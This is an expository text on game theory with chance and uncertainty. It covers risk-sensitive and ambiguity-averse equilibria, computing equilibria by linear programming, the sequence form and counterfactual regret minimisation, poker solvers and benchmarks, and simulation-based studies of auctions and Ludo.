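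In one version of the model, a player evaluates each pure strategy separately, including its risk, and then averages the results. In Crawford's game, player 1 would value a coin toss between T and B at 28/45, the same as either strategy alone, and so would not object to tossing the coin. This method seems reasonable if the player will see the coin land before the opponent moves, but it is less convincing if the player sees only the final winnings, because the two sources of uncertainty then look the same.

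Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, studied games with chance moves that can go on for ever. Each player has a number ρ and values a random payoff X at

−(1/ρ) · ln E[exp(−ρX)],

where E is the average over the chance outcomes. A positive ρ makes a player a pessimist and a negative ρ an optimist. For example, a 1-in-40 chance of 40 dollars is worth 1 dollar on average. It is worth about 25 cents to a pessimist with ρ = 0.1 and about 8.50 dollars to an optimist with ρ = −0.1.

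Brice and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists if no final payoff is negative and endless play gives everyone 0. They conjecture that this remains true with negative payoffs. The pessimists rank gambles by the expected value of −exp(−ρX), so they maximise an expected utility, and Nash's theorem would guarantee an equilibrium in a finite game. The new result is needed because play may never end. The result also assumes that only one player moves at a time and that everyone sees every move, which excludes games like Crawford's.

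### Dice with unknown probabilities

Players may not know the probabilities, for example if a die might be loaded. Economists call this ambiguity. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because it would have to be below ½ when red wins and above ½ when black wins.

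*Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty* (Lo, 1995) replaces each player's single probability distribution over what the others will do with a set of distributions. A common rule, due to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, is to judge each choice by its lowest expected payoff over that set.

We now apply this rule to the bluffing game with its original payoffs. Suppose the players know only that the probability of a strong roll is between 1/6 and 1/2. Player 1 sees the roll before betting, so player 2 must still call with probability 2/3 to keep player 1 indifferent to bluffing after a weak roll. But player 2 evaluates a call using the worst case, in which strong rolls have probability 1/2. A bettor is then strong with probability 1/(1 + b), which equals the required 3/4 when b = 1/3. Player 1 therefore bluffs twice as often as with a fair die, just as when player 2 feared large losses.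 If the die is fair, player 2 wins 1/9 on average but could win 2/9 by always calling.

Ambiguity can also give players a reason to randomise. Suppose a bent coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and a player wins 1 for calling it correctly. Either call has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.3. Tossing a fair coin to choose the call gives an expected payoff of 0.5, whatever the bent coin's bias. Like Alice, the player must commit to the result, because once the fair coin has landed, the chosen call again has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.3. *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to define an equilibrium that includes both Nash equilibrium and playing for the best guarantee as special cases.

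Players may also be able to learn the probabilities. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) studies risk-averse players who use Bayesian learning to estimate the probabilities in Harsanyi's lottery over types.

Brice and colleagues consider players who ignore exact probabilities. An extreme pessimist judges a strategy by the worst payoff that has any chance of occurring, and an extreme optimist by the best. Under the same assumptions as before, games between such players always have an equilibrium. In the bluffing game with two extreme pessimists, one equilibrium is for player 1 to bet on every roll and player 2 to always fold. Player 2 could lose as much as 2 by calling, so player 2 folds and loses 1 every time, even though always calling would win 2/3 on average with a fair die.

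## Computing and estimating equilibria

The earlier games were small enough to solve by hand, usually by finding the probabilities that leave each player indifferent. Poker and most board games are far too large for this. Computers can solve some of them, especially two-player zero-sum games. For the rest, analysts may have to estimate payoffs by playing the game many times.

### Linear programming

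A linear program maximizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Computers solve even large linear programs quickly, and finding an optimal strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is a problem of this kind.

Take the bluffing game with a die, in which player 1 bets on every strong roll and must decide how often to bluff. If player 1 bluffs with probability p after a weak roll, player 1's expected payoff is −2p/3 when player 2 calls and (4p − 1)/3 when player 2 folds. The best guarantee is therefore the largest number v for which

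v ≤ −2p/3 and v ≤ (4p − 1)/3,

with p between 0 and 1. Raising p lowers the first limit and raises the second, so v is largest where they meet, at p = 1/6 and v = −1/9. These are the equilibrium values.

In general, the unknowns are v and one probability for each of player 1's pure strategies, and each of player 2's pure strategies adds a constraint. Player 2 finds the lowest ceiling on player 1's payoff by solving a second linear program, the dual of the first. The two programs always have the same optimal value, which proves the minimax theorem again.

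This approach fails outside zero-sum games because player 2 is no longer trying to minimise player 1's payoff. If an analyst knew which pure strategies each of two players used in equilibrium, the indifference condition would give linear equations for the probabilities. But if each player has 20 pure strategies, there are about a trillion pairs of strategy sets to try.

### The sequence form

Even a zero-sum game can have far too many complete plans to list. Behaviour strategies can be described with fewer numbers, but the expected payoff is nonlinear in those numbers because calculating it involves multiplying them together.

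The sequence form avoids both problems. Instead of the probability of each action, it records the probability of each sequence of the player's own actions, leaving out the chance moves and the other players' moves. In the earlier example, a player can stop for 1 or continue, and can then stop for 0 or continue for 2. If x and y are the probabilities of continuing at the two decisions, the expected payoff is (1 − x) + 2xy. The sequence form uses these weights:

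- r(S), for stopping at once
- r(C), for continuing at the first decision
- r(CS), for continuing and then stopping
- r(CC), for continuing twice

The weights can't be negative, and they must satisfy r(S) + r(C) = 1 and r(CS) + r(CC) = r(C). The expected payoff is now r(S) + 2r(CC), which is linear. Dividing r(CC) by r(C) recovers the behaviour strategy whenever r(C) is positive.

In a two-player game, a player's expected payoff is the sum, over all ends of the tree, of the payoff there multiplied by the probability of the chance moves leading to it and by both players' sequence weights. With one player's weights fixed, this sum is linear in the other's, so the linear program needs only one constraint for each of player 2's sequences rather than one for each plan. For example, a player who sees the roll of a red die and a white die and then chooses between two actions has about 69 billion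 plans but only 72 sequence weights.

Farina traces the idea to a 1962 paper by I. Romanovskii and 1996 work by Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel. It requires perfect recall, since a player who forgets earlier actions can't base later ones on them. Farina adds that researchers long believed computing with complete plans was infeasible, but some learning methods can do it efficiently without listing the plans.

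### How hard general games are

No fast general method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in games that aren't zero-sum. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games in 2006.

PPAD is a class of problems that resemble the walk through rooms in the proof of Scarf's theorem. Each room has at most one entrance and one exit, and a short calculation shows where they lead. Given one room where a path begins, the problem is to find another room where a path begins or ends. There must be one, because there are finitely many rooms and the path can't return to a room it has already visited. But the number of rooms may be exponential in the length of the building's description, so following the path could take far too long.

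Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that it belongs to the class PPAD and that every other problem in the class can be converted into it. A fast method for all games would therefore give a fast method for finding the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

The result is about the hardest games of a given size. Many games are easy to solve, and older methods such as the Lemke–Howson algorithm often work well in practice. With three or more players, the exact equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so the problem is to find an ε-equilibrium for a very small ε.

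Accepting a larger error helps only to some extent. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a fast method by Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis finds a profile in any two-player game from which nobody can gain more than 0.3393 by deviating alone, but that is a large error. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that mixtures of only a few strategies can always achieve a smaller fixed error. Searching through these mixtures takes much less than exponential time, but still too long for large games. Aviad Rubinstein later proved, under a widely used kind of hardness assumption, that no method can be much faster than this search once the error is small enough.

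### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Linear programs for large poker games don't fit in a computer's memory. The usual alternative is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The computer plays both sides of the game repeatedly and adjusts each information set separately:

1. Start with any behaviour strategies, such as equal probabilities for all actions.
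2. At each information set, work out what each action would earn against the opponent's current strategy. Weight each position by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves would lead to it, as if the player had been trying to get there. (This is the "counterfactual" part.)
3. Subtract what the player's current strategy earns there. The difference is the regret for not having chosen that action. Add it to a running total for the action.
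4. In the next round, choose each action with a probability proportional to its running total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, use equal probabilities.
5. After many rounds, output the average of each player's strategies, weighted at each information set by how likely the player's own actions were to lead there.

In the bluffing game, suppose player 1 always bets with a strong roll, and treat the four weak faces as one information set. In round 1, player 1 bluffs half the time and player 2 calls half the time. A bluff is then worth −½ and folding −1, while the current strategy is worth −¾. The regret for not always bluffing is ¼, multiplied by the probability 2/3 of a weak roll, which gives 1/6. The first four rounds go as follows, with the running totals at the end of each round:

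| Round | Probability of bluffing | Probability of calling | Player 1: bluff, fold | Player 2: call, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6, −1/6 | 1/3, −1/3 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 1/6, 1/2 | 1/3, −2 |
| **3** | 1/4 | 1 | −1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, −13/6 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | −1, 2/3 | 1/3, −11/6 |

After round 2, for example, player 1's totals are 1/6 for bluffing and 1/2 for folding, so the new probability of bluffing is (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/2) = 1/4.

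The strategies don't converge. Player 2 calls every bet until round 10 and has stopped calling by round 14. But over the first 16 rounds, player 1 bluffs with an average probability of 0.11 and player 2 calls with an average probability of 0.66, compared with 1/6 and 2/3 at equilibrium.

#### Sampling the chance moves

A full round goes through every possible deal or roll, which is slow when there are many. In 2009 Marc Lanctot and colleagues showed that the computer can sample instead. In the simplest version, it draws the chance moves at random in each round and updates only the information sets consistent with them.

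This works because the sampled regrets are correct on average. In round 1 of the bluffing game, a weak roll adds ¼ to player 1's total for bluffing, and a strong roll adds nothing. A weak roll has probability 2/3, so the average addition is 2/3 × ¼ = 1/6, the same as in the full calculation. The regrets no longer need to be weighted by the probability of the roll, because likely rolls are sampled more often. Sampling makes the totals noisier and requires more rounds, but each round can take much less computation.

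### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy measures how close it is to equilibrium. It is the amount by which the opponent's payoff from a best response exceeds the value of the game to the opponent. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

After the 16 rounds above, player 1 bluffs too rarely, so player 2's best response is to fold to every bet. This holds player 1's expected payoff to −0.1875, below the game's value of −0.1111, so player 1's strategy has an exploitability of 0.0764. Player 2 calls slightly too rarely, so player 1's best response is to bluff with every weak roll. This raises player 1's expected payoff to −0.0989, so player 2's strategy has an exploitability of 0.0122. The two exploitabilities add up to 0.0886, which is also the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone.

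The running totals give the same figure. Each player's largest total is how much more that player would have earned by using the best single plan in every round. After 16 rounds, it is 0.901 for player 1 and 0.517 for player 2, and their sum divided by 16 is 0.0886. In a zero-sum game, dividing the sum of the two largest totals by the number of rounds always gives the combined exploitability of the average strategies.

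The rule for choosing actions keeps the running totals of regret from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the totals divided by the number of rounds shrink towards zero, and exploitability shrinks with them. In larger games, the sum of the positive totals at a player's information sets is an upper limit on that player's overall regret. The argument fails outside two-player zero-sum games, and the average strategies in those other games may not approach an equilibrium. A method that always reached an equilibrium this quickly in such games would contradict the widespread belief that PPAD-complete problems are hard.

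*StratFormer* (2026), a study of how to exploit weak opponents, ran regret minimisation for a million rounds on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and 936 information sets. Exploitability fell below one millionth.

A player can have weaknesses that don't affect their results against an equilibrium opponent. In the bluffing game, a player 1 who never bluffs expects −1/9 against the equilibrium strategy, the same as one who bluffs correctly, but an opponent who noticed could hold this player to −1/3. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, call this a frequency mistake, because the player uses equilibrium actions in the wrong proportions. An opponent who plays a fixed equilibrium strategy can't profit from such mistakes.

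### Solved and unsolved poker

In heads-up limit hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and share five public ones. The rules fix bet sizes and limit the number of raises. In 2015 Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced in *Science* that they had solved the game. Their program, Cepheus, used a faster form of regret minimisation called CFR+, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts.

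The solution is an approximate equilibrium. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from Cepheus on average. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) Luck with the cards affects results so much more that nobody could expect to detect an edge this small in a lifetime of play.

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) estimates that the two-player game tree has more than 10¹⁶⁴ nodes. Strong programs solve simplified versions of the game and often work out parts of it in more detail during play. Libratus, which beat leading professionals in 2017, needed more than 15 million core-hours. As of late 2026, nobody has reported solving the full game, although regret minimisation keeps getting faster. *GPU-CFR* (2026), for example, reports an 80-fold speed-up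 on graphics processors.

Without a solution or an exact best response, researchers often compare programs by having them play each other. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company that makes GTO Wizard AI, report that this program, which approximates an equilibrium, won 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands against the earlier champion Slumbot over 150,000 hands. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against ordinary opposition.

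Language models without special help have lost to GTO Wizard AI. In the March 2026 tests, the best of them, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. Li and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 detailed advice written by poker experts, which reduced its losses from 13.2 to 5.7. These results measure how much the models lose to one opponent, not how much they would lose to a best response.

Because of chance, it takes many hands to judge such a match. The typical error in an average result falls only with the square root of the number of hands, so halving the error takes four times as many hands. The benchmark uses AIVAT, which adjusts the results for luck, for instance by subtracting an estimate of how much better than average a player's cards were. These adjustments average zero, so they don't favour either player. They reduce the standard deviation to about a third, so a match needs only about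 a tenth as many hands.

### Simulating a few strategies

Some games are too complicated to solve even approximately, but a computer can still simulate them. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers choose a few strategies, simulate every combination of them many times, and use the average results as the payoffs of a small strategic game. They then look for equilibria of that game. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the approach to work on automated trading around 2000.

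Their main example is a series of three auctions with three bidders. In each auction, a bidder works out how much the next item would add to the value of what they have already won, and bids a fixed fraction of this amount. The fraction can be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. After 10,000 simulations of each combination, a bidder's average payoffs were:

| The other two bidders | Bid 0.3 | Bid 0.5 | Bid 0.7 |
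|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3 and 0.3** | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| **0.3 and 0.5** | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| **0.3 and 0.7** | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| **0.5 and 0.5** | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| **0.5 and 0.7** | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| **0.7 and 0.7** | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

If all three bidders use 0.3, each gets 51.5, and a bidder who deviates gets 44.2 or 28.9. This is the only pure equilibrium, but all three using 0.5 is almost one too. A bidder there gains just 0.1 by switching to 0.3, and that gain could easily be sampling error.

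The answer also depends on the number of bidders. With five, everyone using 0.3 is no longer an equilibrium, because a bidder who switches to 0.5 raises their payoff from 37.6 to 39.2.

The three-bidder game has 27 combinations, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only ten differ in how many bidders use each fraction. Larger games soon have too many combinations to simulate. Checking whether one pure profile is an equilibrium takes much less work, because it requires simulating only that profile and the unilateral deviations from it. With three bidders and three fractions there are six deviations, but only two need to be simulated if all bidders use the same fraction, because they are interchangeable.

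### A study of Ludo

In *Skill Dominance Analysis*, Banerjee and Mukherjee (2024) applied the same idea to the dice game Ludo. In ordinary Ludo, players race four tokens around a board and can send each other's tokens back by landing on them. The two-player variant lasts a fixed number of turns, and the players alternate rolling three dice. On each turn, the roller uses one die to move a token, the opponent uses one of the other two, and the roller uses the last.

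A token earns a point for each square it travels and 56 more for getting home, and loses its points if the opponent captures it. Sixes, captures and getting a token home all earn extra moves. The player with more points at the end wins.

#### Calculating with average rolls

Banerjee and Mukherjee began with a calculation on paper for the 16-turn game, in which each player has 24 ordinary moves. They added 4 extra moves for sixes and 2/3 of a move for double sixes. They counted 3.5 squares for most moves and 2.5 for a move after a double six, because a third six doesn't count. This gives

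28 × 3.5 + 2/3 × 2.5 ≈ 99.67

squares per player. They then compared three strategies. One tries to bring a leading token home, one advances all the tokens safely without trying to finish, and one mixes the two. Treating captures roughly as coin tosses, they arrived at these points, with player 1's first:

| | Home | Safe | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home** | 159.17, 159.17 | 73, 90.5 | 120, 126 |
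| **Safe** | 90.5, 73 | 99.67, 99.67 | 93, 80.25 |
| **Mixed** | 126, 120 | 80.25, 93 | 103, 103 |

They gave a payoff of 1 to the player with more points, 0 to the other, and ½ to each in a tie. With these payoffs, the safe strategy beats both others, so it is a best response to every strategy. It is weakly rather than strictly dominant because the mixed strategy also beats the home strategy. The only equilibrium is for both players to use the safe strategy.

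If the players cared about points instead, both using the home strategy would also be an equilibrium. Each would get 159.17, and switching would give only 126 or 90.5.

A more basic flaw is that the calculation averages the rolls before working out who wins. It therefore treats a strategy that averages 93 points as always beating an opponent who averages 80.25, although either player could win a real game.

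#### Simulating the games

Banerjee and Mukherjee then wrote programs to play three fully specified strategies:

- The aggressive strategy gets a token home if it can. Otherwise it tries to capture a token, then to reach a safe square, and failing that it moves its first token by the highest roll available.
- The safe strategy, which they call "responsible pair", first brings all four tokens about halfway round the board. It generally tries to get one home only later, or when the opponent is about to do so.
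- The naive strategy keeps moving its first token by the first available roll.

When both players used the safe strategy for 16 turns, they averaged 99.1 and 99.3 points, close to the 99.67 calculated on paper. Average points were a poor guide to winning, however. An aggressive player 1 averaged 114.5 points against a safe opponent's 109.3, but won only 44.42 percent of the games. The aggressive player's scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 72 compared with 44, so large wins raised the average even though the opponent won more often.

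The naive strategy lost heavily to both of the others at every length. The table shows how often player 1 won when both players used one of the other two:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | 16 turns | 20 turns | 24 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | **Safe** | 49.68% | 48.49% | 48.77% |
| **Aggressive** | **Safe** | 44.42% | 50.06% | 58.99% |
| **Safe** | **Aggressive** | 49.88% | 47.09% | 35.89% |
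| **Aggressive** | **Aggressive** | 48.12% | 48.69% | 49.31% |

Player 2's win rate is the remainder, which counts any ties as wins for player 2.

At 16 turns, the only exact equilibrium is for both players to play safe. If only player 1 switches to aggressive play, their win rate falls from 49.68 to 44.42 percent. If only player 2 switches, their win rate falls from 50.32 to 50.12 percent. Switching to the naive strategy is far worse for either player.

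With 20 or 24 turns, the only equilibrium is for both players to be aggressive. With 20 turns, player 1 would lose 1.6 percentage points by switching to safe play, and player 2 would lose about 1.4. With 24 turns, the losses would be 13.4 and 9.7 points. A longer game gives the aggressive player more time to bring tokens home, which probably explains the change.

#### Which results are solid

The 16-turn equilibrium depends on a gap of 0.2 percentage points for player 2, which is smaller than both the sampling error of 0.5 in each win rate and the error of about 0.7 in the difference between two independent win rates. If the true gap has the opposite sign, the equilibrium is for player 1 to play safe and player 2 to be aggressive. When Banerjee and Mukherjee ignored gains of up to 0.5 points, both profiles counted as approximate equilibria. The 24-turn result is far outside the sampling error,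 and the 20-turn gaps are about twice the error in a difference.

The number of simulated games isn't entirely clear. The text gives 1,000 for each combination of strategies, but a win rate near one half would then have an error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. An error of 0.5 points fits about 10,000 games. A rate such as 49.68 percent also can't come from 1,000 games, which would give a whole number of tenths. If the number really were 1,000, the 20-turn result would be in doubt too.

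The study also covers a four-player version with five dice. In the only exact equilibrium at 8 and 12 turns, the first three players play safe and the fourth plays aggressively. Banerjee and Mukherjee suggest that this is because the fourth player rolls first on the eighth turn, when tokens start to meet, and can choose from all five dice to make a capture.

At 16 turns that profile is still an equilibrium, but so is one in which only the second player is aggressive. In the first, player 1 would lose 0.35 points by turning aggressive, which is well within the sampling error. If we ignore gains from deviating of up to about 3.2 points, the 16-turn game has eight approximate equilibria, so we can hardly distinguish between safe and aggressive play there from these data.

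#### Strategies that nobody simulated

The study's main limit is that it checks only two alternatives for each player, while a Ludo player has an enormous number of possible plans. A combination of strategies can be an equilibrium among the three listed ones even if a player could gain by switching to an unlisted one. More simulations would reduce the sampling error, but they wouldn't test any of these other deviations.

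None of the three strategies takes account of the score or the number of turns left. A Ludo player who took the scores into account, as the best policy for Pig does, and played safe when ahead and aggressively when behind might beat both strategies. If so, the equilibria in the study aren't equilibria of the full game.

Adding strategies can test an equilibrium further. In the auction example, Wellman and colleagues also simulated a bidder who used a fraction of 0.4 while the other two used 0.3. This bidder got about 50.5, less than the 51.5 from using 0.3, so all three bidders using 0.3 was still an equilibrium. But nobody tested a bidder whose fraction depends on the results of earlier auctions.

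Researchers can also automate the search for profitable deviations. They find an equilibrium among a list of strategies, train a program to do as well as possible against it, add the resulting strategy to the list and repeat. If the new strategy earns more than the equilibrium strategies do, it is a profitable deviation. If it doesn't, there is stronger evidence for the equilibrium, but the training may have missed a better strategy.
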